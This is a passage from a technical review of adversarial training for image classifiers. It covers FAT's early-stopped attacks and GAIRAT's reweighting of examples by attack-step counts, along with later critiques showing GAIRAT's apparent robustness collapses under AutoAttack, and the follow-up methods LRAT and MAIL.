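# The influence of Jingfeng Zhang's FAT and GAIRAT on later adversarial training research

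## Adversarial training and the choice of attack strength

Adversarial training makes neural networks, most often image classifiers, harder to fool with adversarial examples. These are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the network misclassifies them. People usually cannot see the change. This vulnerability matters most where a wrong label can do harm, as in medicine and automated driving. During training, a program repeatedly attacks the network, and the network learns from the altered inputs.

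In 2020 a group around Jingfeng Zhang, then at the National University of Singapore, proposed two changes to adversarial training. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced friendly adversarial training (FAT), which stops each attack early. Zhang and Xilie Xu of Shandong University are equal first authors of that paper. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) followed with GAIRAT, which gives more weight to examples that are easy to attack. FAT concerns the strength of the training attacks, which every user of adversarial training has to choose.

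### The inner search and the outer update

Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form in 2018, as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{z\in B_i}\ \ell(f(z),y_i)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $x_i$ is one of $n$ training images with the correct label $y_i$, and $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The set $B_i$ contains every image $z$ whose pixels each differ from those of $x_i$ by at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation bound. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, researchers usually set $\epsilon$ to 8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The inner maximisation searches for the most damaging image in each set, and the outer minimisation adjusts the network to lower the average loss on these images. The average weights all examples equally, and "standard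 AT" below refers to this version.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\left(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^{(t)}}\,\ell(f(x^{(t)}),y)\right)\right)$$

The search starts from the original image or a slightly noisy copy. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value increases the loss, and each step moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that increases it. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any pixel that has left the permitted range. PGD-10, a common choice in training, takes ten such steps, and PGD-20 takes twenty.

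Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the trained network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under attack, and it means little unless the attack is named. PGD follows the network's gradients, but some training methods make those gradients uninformative, a fault known as gradient masking. PGD then fails to find adversarial examples even though they exist, so evaluators also use other attacks. The CW attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, optimizes the gap between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them.

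Late in training, robust accuracy on test images tends to fall while it still rises on the training images. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter documented this robust overfitting in 2020. The result of comparing two methods can therefore depend on whether each is measured at its best checkpoint (a saved state of the network) or its last one.

### Raising the strength by schedule

An untrained network is unlikely to fit the examples that a full-strength attack produces. Two earlier methods address this with curriculum learning, which starts with easy tasks and moves to harder ones. Curriculum adversarial training (CAT), from 2018, increases the number of PGD steps as training goes on. Dynamic adversarial training (DAT), from 2019, controls how well the attack has converged. It measures convergence with the first-order stationary condition, which indicates how close PGD is to a point where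 further steps stop raising the loss. DAT allows poorly converged attacks at first and requires better convergence later.

Both methods require the developer to decide when to make the attacks harder, and Zhang and colleagues object that neither has a principled rule for this. A third kind of schedule leaves the number of attack steps unchanged and widens the perturbation bound from zero over the first epochs (passes through the training data). *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested this over 10, 15 and 20 epochs on ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. At least in that setting, the gradual increase did not improve robustness. Accuracy under AutoAttack was between 48.17% and 48.48% with it and 48.51% without it.

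### Friendly adversarial training

FAT is motivated by a problem its developers call cross-over mixture. PGD keeps raising the loss after an image has crossed the decision boundary, the surface where the network's predicted class changes. With enough steps, an altered image of a bird can end up far in among images of deer. The network then has to give different labels to points that overlap, while also classifying the unaltered images correctly.

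To look for this overlap inside a network, Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on unaltered CIFAR-10 images of birds and deer, attacked it, and projected the output of its seventh layer onto two dimensions. The two classes were separate for natural images, mixed heavily after PGD-20, and mixed much less when the attack stopped at the first misclassification. The same pattern appeared in a larger network with deer, horses and trucks. These plots show that full-strength attacks cause overlap in the networks examined. They also make it plausible that the overlap lowers accuracy, but they do not isolate the cause.

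FAT changes the inner search. Instead of the altered image with the highest loss, it looks for the one with the lowest loss among those that the network misclassifies by a clear margin:

$$z_i=\arg\min_{z\in B_i}\ \ell(f(z),y_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(f(z),y_i)-\min_{y}\ell(f(z),y)\ \ge\ \rho$$

The constraint requires the loss for the correct label to exceed the loss for the label the network predicts by at least $\rho$, a small positive number, so the network must misclassify the image with some confidence. The minimisation then keeps the image as close to the correct side of the decision boundary as the constraint allows. If the network classifies every image in the permitted set correctly, no image meets the constraint, and FAT uses the one with the highest loss, as standard AT does.

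In practice, a small change to PGD approximates this search. The algorithm, PGD-K-$\tau$, checks the network's prediction before each step. Once the prediction is wrong, it takes $\tau$ more steps and stops; if the prediction stays right, it runs for the full $K$ steps. Suppose $K$ is 10 and an image crosses the boundary at the fourth step. With $\tau=0$, the network trains on the image after step four, and with $\tau=2$, on the image after step six. When $\tau=0$, the network trains on the unaltered image if it misclassifies that image before any attack. The product of $\tau$ and the step size $\alpha$ corresponds to $\rho$, and setting $\tau=K$ gives ordinary PGD.

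In tests of $\tau$ values from 0 to 10 on ResNet-18 and a smaller network, natural accuracy fell as $\tau$ grew, while robust accuracy rose at first and levelled off at around $\tau=2$. The developers recommend values from 0 to 3.

FAT's attacks get stronger during training without a schedule. Early on, a step or two is enough to fool the network. As the network improves, PGD needs more steps to push an image across the decision boundary, and the stopping rule allows them. Zhang and colleagues found that the average number of gradient computations per image rose over 100 epochs, with small jumps at epochs 60 and 90, when they cut the learning rate to a tenth. The average stayed below the fixed $K$ of standard AT, so FAT requires less computation.

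### What the theorem proves

The developers also offer a theoretical justification. Let the adversarial risk $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)$ be the probability that an input has at least one misclassified version within the perturbation bound. For any non-negative loss that is never smaller than the 0/1 error (1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a right one), their theorem gives

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(X),Y)+\mathbb{E}\,\ell^*(f(X'),Y)$$

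where $X'$ is an altered version of $X$. The term $\ell^*$ is the smallest loss plus $\rho$ when the network misclassifies $X'$, and the largest loss when it classifies $X'$ correctly.

The proof splits the adversarial risk into two parts. The first comes from inputs that the network misclassifies without any attack, and the ordinary loss bounds it. The second comes from inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary. Each of these has at least one misclassified version, and the loss at any misclassified point is at least 1. The bound holds whichever misclassified version is used, so choosing the one with the lowest loss gives a tighter bound than always choosing the one with the highest.

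The tighter bound is a good reason to think friendly examples are legitimate, but only a weak reason to think they train better networks, which has to be tested by experiment. A bound can be closer to the true risk for every network and still lead training to a less robust one, because training depends on how the bound changes with the network's parameters. For example, the tightest possible bound on the 0/1 error is the 0/1 error itself, which is useless for training because its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

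### Whether the extra accuracy comes free

Zhang and colleagues concluded that a network can gain robustness without giving up natural accuracy. Their main test used WRN-32-10, a large Wide ResNet, on CIFAR-10. FAT reached 89.34% natural accuracy, compared with 87.30% for standard adversarial training, and 46.13% accuracy under the PGD-20 attack, compared with 45.80%.

The table's rows for standard AT, CAT and DAT come from the 2019 paper on DAT, so those models were not trained in the same run as FAT. CAT scored 77.43% on natural images and 46.06% under PGD-20, and FAT beat it on both measures. DAT scored 85.03% and 48.70%, which made it more robust than FAT. FAT became more robust than DAT only when its developers doubled the training bound to 16/255. This raised its PGD-20 accuracy to 49.86% but lowered its natural accuracy to 87.00%, slightly below standard AT, so neither FAT network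 beat both standard AT on natural accuracy and DAT on robustness.

Early stopping had the same effect on TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training that adds a term comparing predictions on natural and adversarial inputs. Natural accuracy rose from 84.92% to 86.60%, while PGD-20 accuracy fell from 56.61% to 55.98%. With the doubled bound, natural accuracy was 84.39% and PGD-20 accuracy was 57.12%. FAT still has the advantage of tolerating large training bounds. On ResNet-18, standard AT broke down once the bound passed about 0.06, roughly twice the usual value, while FAT held up well beyond that point.

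The choice of checkpoint is a more serious problem. The FAT paper compared only last checkpoints, by which time overfitting has removed much of standard AT's robustness. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, which shares five authors with the FAT paper, reports both best and last checkpoints and adds a stronger attack, PGD+, with five random starts of 40 steps each. Under PGD+, the two methods are nearly level at the last checkpoint, with 45.80% for FAT and 46.08% for standard AT, but at the best checkpoint FAT is about five points behind, with 46.14% against 51.28%. The paper nonetheless describes FAT as improving accuracy with "little degradation of robustness", which is true of its PGD-20 figures (51.24% against 51.96%) but hard to reconcile with the PGD+ ones.

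Under AutoAttack, the gap is smaller but in the same direction. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the weighting method MAIL, used FAT as a baseline and found it about one point behind standard AT on both networks tested. On ResNet-18, that difference is barely larger than the spread across the five runs. Three of the paper's eight authors, Bo Han, Gang Niu and Masashi Sugiyama, had also worked on FAT, so the result does not come from a competing group.

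Pang and colleagues at Tsinghua University had no such connection, and their comparison is the most careful. They had noticed that papers differ in basic settings such as weight decay, a penalty on large network parameters, and that a small change in weight decay can change robust accuracy by more than seven points. They therefore kept all other settings fixed when they tested FAT's stopping rule, using three schedules for increasing $\tau$. Accuracy fell by about a point or less under PGD-10 and by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack.

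| Test on CIFAR-10 | Network | Attack | Natural accuracy, standard AT → FAT (%) | Robust accuracy, standard AT → FAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, last checkpoint | WRN-32-10 | PGD-20 | 87.30 → 89.34 | 45.80 → 46.13 |
| *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, last checkpoint | WRN-32-10 | PGD+ | 86.62 → 88.18 | 46.08 → 45.80 |
| Same paper, best checkpoint | WRN-32-10 | PGD+ | 86.92 → 89.16 | 51.28 → 46.14 |
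| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 84.86 → 87.97 | 44.90 → 43.90 |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-32-10 | AutoAttack | 87.80 → 89.70 | 48.46 → 47.48 |
| Pang and colleagues, three timetables | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 82.52 → 85.67 to 86.56 | 48.51 → 45.96 to 46.60 |

FAT improves natural accuracy in every test, by between about one and a half and four points. It is less robust under every attack stronger than PGD-20, though the size of the loss is uncertain. The five-point gap is an outlier, and one to two and a half points is the more likely range. On these figures the trade-off is fair, and a user who cares about ordinary performance as much as about attacks may well want to make it.

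### Earlier, parallel and later work

Early stopping predates FAT. Pang and colleagues trace it to the runner-up in the defence track of a 2018 adversarial vision challenge at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Chawin Sitawarin, Supriyo Chakraborty and David Wagner developed it independently in 2020 as ATES (adversarial training with early stopping), which the FAT paper acknowledges as support for its own formulation. FAT contributed an explicit objective, a simple algorithm and systematic tests.

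Some later researchers used FAT as a ready-made defence. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied how a defender might switch at random between several defences. They chose FAT to represent adversarial training because it balanced natural and robust accuracy and because earlier work had shown that it worked on both convolutional networks and vision transformers, a newer type of image model. Its robustness was uneven across two entries in their CIFAR-10 results, which are most likely FAT on a ResNet and FAT on a vision transformer. The first had 81.89% natural accuracy and 52.00% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried on it, and the second had 92.36% and 25.00%. Their choice of FAT shows that it was a known method, but the study did not develop the idea of friendly examples further.

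Two papers from 2026 return to the question of attack strength, but neither cites FAT or GAIRAT, and both are best regarded as parallel work. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, published in May, deal with data in which some classes are much rarer than others. Their method, RobustLT, sets a separate perturbation bound for each class:

$$\epsilon_y=(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon+\alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{\log K_y}}{\sum_{y'}P(y')\sqrt{\log K_{y'}}}\,\epsilon$$

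In this formula, $K_y$ is the size of the largest class divided by the size of class $y$, $P(y')$ is the share of the data in class $y'$, and $\alpha$, which is not the step size here, controls how much the bounds differ between classes. Rare classes get larger bounds and common classes get smaller ones, while the average over the data stays at $\epsilon$. The method also raises each bound from zero over the first part of training. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class has 50 times as many images as its smallest, RobustLT raised standard AT's natural accuracy from 58.25% to 61.59% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 26.15% to 27.49%. Raising the bounds over too long a period increased natural accuracy but reduced robustness, much as a low $\tau$ does in FAT. RobustLT sets attack strength by class size and a schedule, whereas FAT sets it by the network's errors. The theoretical analysis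 builds on a 2024 study of curriculum adversarial training, which places the method closer to the work that followed from CAT.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, share FAT's doubts about worst-case examples but aim for probabilistic robustness, the chance that a randomly drawn perturbation fails to fool the network. They draw adversarial examples from a probability distribution and weight each one by $\exp(-\beta\ell)$, where $\ell$ is its loss, so that the most extreme count for less. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, probabilistic robustness at the largest scale tested was 80.62%, against 77.03% for standard AT, but accuracy under PGD fell from 45.80% to 32.53%. The weights seem to contribute little. With $\beta$ at 0.001, the paper's example value, a difference of 5 in loss changes the weight by only half a per cent. When the researchers removed the weights,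 probabilistic robustness was still 79.81% and PGD accuracy was 32.15%, so most of the gain in probabilistic robustness, and nearly all of the drop in PGD accuracy, came from how they drew the examples.

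## Weighting examples by the number of attack steps

FAT changes how training images are altered but gives them all equal weight. GAIRAT keeps the full-strength attack of standard AT and changes how much each image counts. It was designed to increase robustness while keeping natural accuracy about the same, the reverse of FAT's goal.

### The argument for unequal weights

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* bases its case for weighting examples on capacity, meaning how much a network of a given size can fit in a given amount of training. A ResNet-18 can fit the unaltered CIFAR-10 training images perfectly. In the paper's experiments, networks of several sizes could not perfectly fit adversarial examples within 100 epochs, and adding many more parameters reduced the error only modestly. Larger perturbation bounds made fitting harder, and at 16/255, ResNet-18 did not completely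 fit even the natural images. The paper's explanation is that adversarial training requires the same prediction throughout a region around each image, and the volume of that region grows exponentially with the number of pixels. It argues that if a network cannot fit everything, training should use its capacity on the images that most affect the position of the decision boundary.

GAIRAT's developers call images near the decision boundary "attackable" and images far from it "guarded". As the network improves, guarded images come to outnumber attackable ones. When the developers ran standard AT on ResNet-18, the number of guarded images jumped at epoch 30, when they divided the learning rate by 10, and kept rising. From then on, the network correctly classified most of the training examples even under attack. The developers attribute robust overfitting to this imbalance, because the network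 keeps training on examples it already classifies correctly and learns little from the few it still gets wrong.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observed the same pattern in *Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training*, another paper with Jingfeng Zhang as joint first author. The share of attackable images fell rapidly after epoch 30, just as accuracy under PGD-20 stopped rising and began to drop. The two changes may be linked, but the learning rate also fell then and could have caused both. Instead of relying on weights, Chen and colleagues created more attackable examples by averaging pairs of attackable images. About 90% of these blends were attackable.

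GAIRAT argues that adversarial training needs a separate measure of importance because it weakens the weighting already present in the ordinary loss. That loss favours difficult examples, since it is large for wrong predictions and close to zero for confident, correct ones. In adversarial training, however, the attack pushes every example towards the highest loss it can find, and the network learns to prevent such high losses. The size of the loss then distinguishes less clearly between important and unimportant examples, which GAIRAT calls the blocking effect. The argument is plausible, but the paper supports it by reasoning and does not measure how the spread of losses changes.

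### From step counts to weights

GAIRAT's measure is the geometry value $\kappa$, the number of PGD steps it takes to make the network misclassify an image. Before each of the $K$ steps, the algorithm checks the network's prediction and adds one to $\kappa$ if it is still correct. The attack always runs all $K$ steps, whereas FAT would stop it early, and the network trains on the final image. The value of $\kappa$ ranges from 0, for an image the network misclassifies before any attack, to $K$, for one it classifies correctly at every check. The count adds little computation because PGD already computes the network's output at each step.

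A formula then turns the count into a weight:

$$\omega=\frac{1+\tanh\left(\lambda+5\left(1-2\kappa/K\right)\right)}{2}$$

The function $\tanh$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, so the weight falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $\kappa$ rises. The constant $\lambda$ shifts the curve. At $\lambda=0$ the weight is one half when $\kappa=K/2$, and as $\lambda$ goes to infinity every weight becomes 1, which gives standard AT. The algorithm then divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch, the small group of images that the network processes together.

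Suppose a batch contains four images, with $K=10$ and $\lambda=0$:

| Geometry value $\kappa$ | Input to $\tanh$ | Weight $\omega$ | Share of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.99995 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.98201 | 0.491 |
| 7 | −2 | 0.01799 | 0.009 |
| 10 | −5 | 0.00005 | 0.00002 |

Standard AT would give each image a share of 0.25. Under GAIRAT, two images account for 99% of the total weight, and the first counts about 22,000 times as much as the last. Images that PGD never breaks therefore have almost no effect on training. The same is true of images that PGD breaks only at the tenth step, because the last check comes before that step and they also get $\kappa=10$. An image is "guarded" only relative to ten steps of one particular attack, and Wang and colleagues later showed an image that a modified PGD broke only at step 15.

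Step counts mean little for an untrained network, so GAIRAT keeps all weights equal during a burn-in period, which lasted 60 of the 120 epochs in the main experiment. The developers call the formula a heuristic and say the best choice of weights is an open question. They also tried a straight-line decrease and a gentler S-curve, but the $\tanh$ version, the steepest of the three, gave the highest robust accuracy. Lowering $\lambda$ raised it further but somewhat reduced natural accuracy. They made these comparisons with PGD-20, an attack closely related to the one used in training.

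The weights can be used with other methods. GAIR-FAT computes $\kappa$ during FAT's early-stopped attack and weights the resulting examples. GAIR-TRADES applies the weights to the part of the TRADES loss for natural images.

### The original results

On WRN-32-10, GAIRAT's best checkpoint reached 57.81% accuracy under PGD-20 and 55.61% under PGD+, compared with 51.96% and 51.28% for standard AT. Its natural accuracy was 85.75%, about a point lower than standard AT's. GAIR-FAT beat standard AT on both natural accuracy, at 88.59%, and PGD-20 accuracy, at 56.21%, which led Zhang and colleagues to conjecture that robustness and accuracy need not conflict. The GAIRAT paper received review scores of 7, 8 and 8, according to *ICLR2021 OpenReviewData*, and became an oral presentation at ICLR.

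The paper also presents GAIRAT as a remedy for robust overfitting, but in its own results the benefit depends on the attack. Between the best and last checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-20 fell by 4.1 points for GAIRAT and 5.2 for standard AT. Under PGD+, GAIRAT had no advantage, with accuracy falling by 5.3 points for GAIRAT and 5.2 for standard AT.

To check that its attacks were strong enough, the GAIRAT paper increased the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100 and found that accuracy levelled off. This rules out an attack that stops too soon, but not a loss function that gives the attack poor directions, since every version followed the same loss. The appendix already contained a warning sign, as the CW attack reduced the accuracy of both GAIRAT and standard AT to around 40% on ResNet-18. The paper attributed this to a mismatch between PGD training and the CW attack and left it for future work.

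### Scaling the logits

Hitaj and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, found the weakness by multiplying the network's logits, its class scores before conversion to probabilities, by a constant inside the PGD attack. With a factor of 10, the accuracy of a GAIRAT network trained only on CIFAR-10 dropped from about 55% to 44%. Standard AT and FAT, by contrast, were most vulnerable to the attack without any scaling.

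The test is fair because multiplying every logit by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so the original network misclassifies any image that the scaled network does. Ordinary PGD missed these adversarial examples even though they were within the perturbation bound, which is an instance of gradient masking.

The gradient of the usual training loss, cross-entropy, shows why scaling helps:

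$$\nabla_x\,\ell=\sum_{j\neq y}p_j\left(\nabla_x z_j-\nabla_x z_y\right)$$

Here $z_j$ is the logit of class $j$, $p_j$ is its predicted probability, and $y$ is the correct class. The attack pushes the image towards each wrong class with a strength proportional to that class's probability. It succeeds once any wrong class has a higher logit than the correct class, and the best target is usually the wrong class with the highest logit. If the logits are close together, the probabilities are nearly equal, so the attack pushes the image towards many classes at once, often in conflicting directions.

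Suppose that, among ten classes, the correct one has a logit of 1, its strongest rival 0.8 and the other eight 0. The rival accounts for only 22% of the loss gradient's total weight on the wrong classes. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises its share to 99.7%. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so the attack can benefit from a better gradient direction but not from a larger gradient.

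When the logits are already far apart, the ordinary gradient points mainly toward the wrong class with the highest logit. Scaling the logits then pushes the correct class's probability so close to 1 that the computer may round the gradient to zero, which would explain why the scaled attack did worse against standard AT and FAT. GAIRAT's 44% is also below the 46.73% its developers reported for standard AT under PGD-20 at the last checkpoint, but the two figures come from different evaluations, so the comparison is rough.

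### Results under CW and AutoAttack

Hitaj and colleagues had not run AutoAttack on the network trained only on CIFAR-10. Gao, Liu and colleagues did so a few months later in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) and found a much larger drop. Two of them, Gang Niu and Bo Han, had also worked on GAIRAT, so this criticism came partly from within the original group.

The paper introduces locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT) as an alternative and compares it with GAIRAT and standard AT. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 at epoch 60 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

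| Data | Method | Natural (%) | PGD-20 (%) | CW (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard AT | 82.88 | 51.16 | 49.74 | 48.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAIRAT | 80.97 | 56.29 | 45.77 | 32.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | LRAT | 82.80 | 53.01 | 50.49 | 48.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 78.90 | 53.26 | 51.74 | 48.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAIR-TRADES | 78.55 | 60.90 | 43.39 | 35.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | LRAT-TRADES | 78.83 | 55.21 | 52.97 | 48.24 |
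| SVHN | Standard AT | 92.38 | 55.97 | 52.90 | 47.84 |
| SVHN | GAIRAT | 90.31 | 62.96 | 47.17 | 38.74 |
| SVHN | LRAT | 92.30 | 59.76 | 55.47 | 47.65 |

GAIRAT's weights raised accuracy under PGD by between five and eight points in all three comparisons, but lowered it under AutoAttack by between nine and sixteen. On CIFAR-10, the network appeared five points more robust than standard AT under PGD but was sixteen points less robust under AutoAttack. Gao and colleagues also tested WRN-32-10, but they report identical accuracy and spread for GAIRAT under CW and AutoAttack. This is probably a copying error, so the ResNet-18 figures are more reliable.

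Gao and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that GAIRAT gives little weight to most of the data, with about four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images weighted below 0.2. The other is that an image's vulnerability depends on the attack. They ranked the 50,000 training images by how badly PGD damaged the network's prediction, did the same with CW, and compared the 10,000 most vulnerable images from each ranking. The two groups differed substantially, though the paper shows this in plots and does not give the size of the overlap. If an image is safe from PGD but not from CW, GAIRAT may almost remove it from training.

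*Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) supports the first explanation. In its tests, GAIRAT and MAIL both did better than standard AT under PGD but much worse under CW and AutoAttack, likely, it argues, because less vulnerable examples lost influence. Its own method, which keeps more weight on those examples, beat GAIRAT by 9.6 points under AutoAttack on WRN-34-10. Neglect of less vulnerable examples is therefore a credible cause, but the two methods also measure vulnerability differently, which could explain the gap too.

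### Whether a different attack is a fair test

The published GAIRAT paper concedes that the method "cannot perform equally well on all existing attacks". It argues that nobody can expect training against one attack to protect against every other, and suggests adding more attacks to GAIRAT as future work.

This is not a good defence, because AutoAttack searches the same set of permitted images as PGD. Adversarial training is meant to make the network reliable on that whole set, and PGD is only a practical way to search it. If another method finds adversarial examples there, the network lacks the robustness that its developers claimed. The defence would be good if the new attacks instead made a different kind of change, such as rotating the image or exceeding the perturbation bound.

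The results for standard AT also count against the reply. Like GAIRAT, standard AT trains only on PGD examples, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 2.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, while GAIRAT's was 23.7 points lower. A general mismatch between training and testing cannot explain such a difference. Training on the attack used in the test did not solve the problem either. When Gao and colleagues trained GAIRAT with CW instead of PGD, its accuracy under CW still dropped in the same way. They conclude that the weighting formula works only for PGD.

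### The model on RobustBench

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack, lists a much better result for GAIRAT, with 89.36% natural accuracy and 59.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The listed model differs from ordinary GAIRAT in both its data and its loss, so this does not necessarily contradict the result of Gao and colleagues.

The model, GAIR-RST, builds on robust self-training (RST), which Yair Carmon and colleagues introduced in 2019. RST adds 500,000 images to the CIFAR-10 training set, with labels assigned by another network, and uses the TRADES loss. GAIR-RST trains on the same images with this loss:

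$$\ell(f(x),y)+\beta\left[\omega\,D(x_{\mathrm{PGD}},x)+(1-\omega)\,D(x_{\mathrm{CW}},x)\right]$$

The term $D$ measures how much the network's prediction for an altered image differs from its prediction for the original, and $\beta$ sets the importance of this difference. The weight $\omega$ comes from the same $\tanh$ formula, which now sets how much each attack counts for each image. It is close to 1 for an image that PGD breaks easily, so the PGD version counts most, and close to 0 for a guarded image, so the CW version counts most. The two weights always add up to 1, so all images count equally and none drops out of training.

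The original RST model is the right comparison for GAIR-RST because it has the same architecture and extra data. It has 89.69% natural accuracy and 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack, one place below GAIR-RST on the leaderboard. GAIR-RST leads by only 0.11 points and was evaluated on a slightly easier test, with a perturbation bound of 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255. The extra data therefore account for the high score, and the weights contribute no clear improvement.

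### Weighting attacks within each example

LRAT resembles GAIR-RST in combining several attacks on each image, although Gao and colleagues present it as a response to ordinary GAIRAT. It makes $m$ altered versions of each training image, one per attack, and gives each version its own weight. The loss for image $i$ is

$$\left[C-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\omega_{ij}\right]_{+}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\omega_{ij}\,\ell(f(\tilde{x}_{ij}),y_i),\qquad \omega_{ij}=\alpha\,(1-V_{ij})^{\beta}$$

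Here $\tilde{x}_{ij}$ is the version that attack $j$ produces, and $V_{ij}$ measures how well the network withstands it. For PGD, $V$ is the predicted probability of the correct class, and for CW, it is that probability minus the probability of the strongest wrong class. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants, unrelated to the step size and the TRADES setting. The bracket with a plus sign equals zero if its contents are negative. It gives the natural image some weight whenever the other weights add up to less than $C$, which prevents an image from losing all its weight.

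Gao and colleagues trained with PGD and CW and set $\alpha=2$, $\beta=0.5$ and $C=0.1$. Before normalisation, the PGD version of an image gets a weight of 0.2 if the correct class has a probability of 0.99, and a weight of 2 if that probability is 0. The name "local" is slightly misleading, because some images still count for more than others, but the ratio here is 10 to 1, compared with 22,000 to 1 between the extremes in GAIRAT.

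LRAT avoids GAIRAT's collapse, but it hardly improves on equal weights. On CIFAR-10 it gained 1.9 points over standard AT under PGD and 0.8 under CW, the two attacks used in its training. Under AutoAttack the gain was 0.03 points, far less than the variation between runs, and on SVHN LRAT was slightly behind. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement under AutoAttack is minor, which they attribute to not training on AutoAttack. They recommend using several different attacks while keeping some weight on every image.

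Their ablation, which removed parts of the method one at a time, suggests that the floor matters more than the choice of attacks. Without the floor, accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.72% with weighted PGD examples alone, 47.81% with CW alone and 47.80% with both, all below the 48.57% of standard AT. Adding the floor raised accuracy to 48.60% when the leftover weight went to the natural image, and to 48.90% when it went to the PGD version. The latter variant guarantees every image some adversarial training, as standard AT does.

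## Weighting examples by probability margins

MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning) keeps GAIRAT's principle that images near the decision boundary deserve more weight, but measures nearness by the network's predicted probabilities instead of the number of attack steps. Wang and colleagues released it in June 2021, eight months after the GAIRAT paper. Three of them had also worked on both FAT and GAIRAT, so MAIL is partly the original group's revision.

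### Two objections to step counts

One objection to the geometry value $\kappa$ is that it takes only a few whole-number values, so images that differ in vulnerability often share one. The maximum, $\kappa=10$, is the most ambiguous. Wang and colleagues found that a small share of the CIFAR-10 images with this value were easy to attack, and they blame GAIRAT's poor accuracy under the CW attack on the tiny weights these images receive.

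The other objection is that $\kappa$ depends on the path the attack takes. On one image, the loss under plain PGD stopped rising at about the 14th step, and the attack had still not fooled the network after 50 steps, so the image had a $\kappa$ of 50 and looked very robust. Wang and colleagues then added a line search, which chose the step size that raised the loss most, and momentum, which carried over part of the previous movement to help the attack get past points where PGD stalls. The modified attack fooled the network at about the 15th step.

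A single image shows that this error can happen, but not how often. Counting the steps of the better attack would not solve the problem, because its steps differ in length and its path could also miss an adversarial example.

### Three margins

MAIL replaces the count with the probabilistic margin (PM), the predicted probability of the correct class minus that of its strongest rival:

$$\mathrm{PM}(x,y)=p_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}p_j(x)$$

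The margin runs from −1 to 1. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 and the rival 0.4, the margin is 0.2. It is zero on the decision boundary and negative when the network is wrong. Wang and colleagues define three versions:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{nat}}&=\mathrm{PM}(x,y)\\
\mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{adv}}&=\mathrm{PM}(x^{(K)},y)\\
\mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{dif}}&=p_y(x)-p_y(x^{(\kappa)})
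\end{aligned}$$

The natural margin uses the unaltered image $x$, and the adversarial margin uses $x^{(K)}$, the image after all $K$ attack steps. The difference margin measures how far the correct class's probability falls by step $\kappa$, when PGD first succeeds. It is meant as a continuous counterpart to $\kappa$, where a larger fall indicates a safer image. This interpretation fails for images PGD never breaks. If ten steps lower the probability only from 0.95 to 0.90, the difference margin is 0.05, which would mark a very robust image as vulnerable. Wang and colleagues left the difference margin out of their main experiments, saying that its range differs from the natural margin's and its meaning is similar.

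"Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training" calls its margins path-independent because two attacks that end at the same altered image give the same value. This property is narrower than the name suggests, because the adversarial margin still depends on where the attack ends. If PGD stalls, the margin makes the image look safer than it is. The natural margin avoids this problem because it uses no attack, while the difference margin includes $\kappa$ in its definition.

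### From margins to weights

MAIL converts the margin into a weight with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1:

$$\omega=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(-\gamma\,(\mathrm{PM}-\beta)\right)$$

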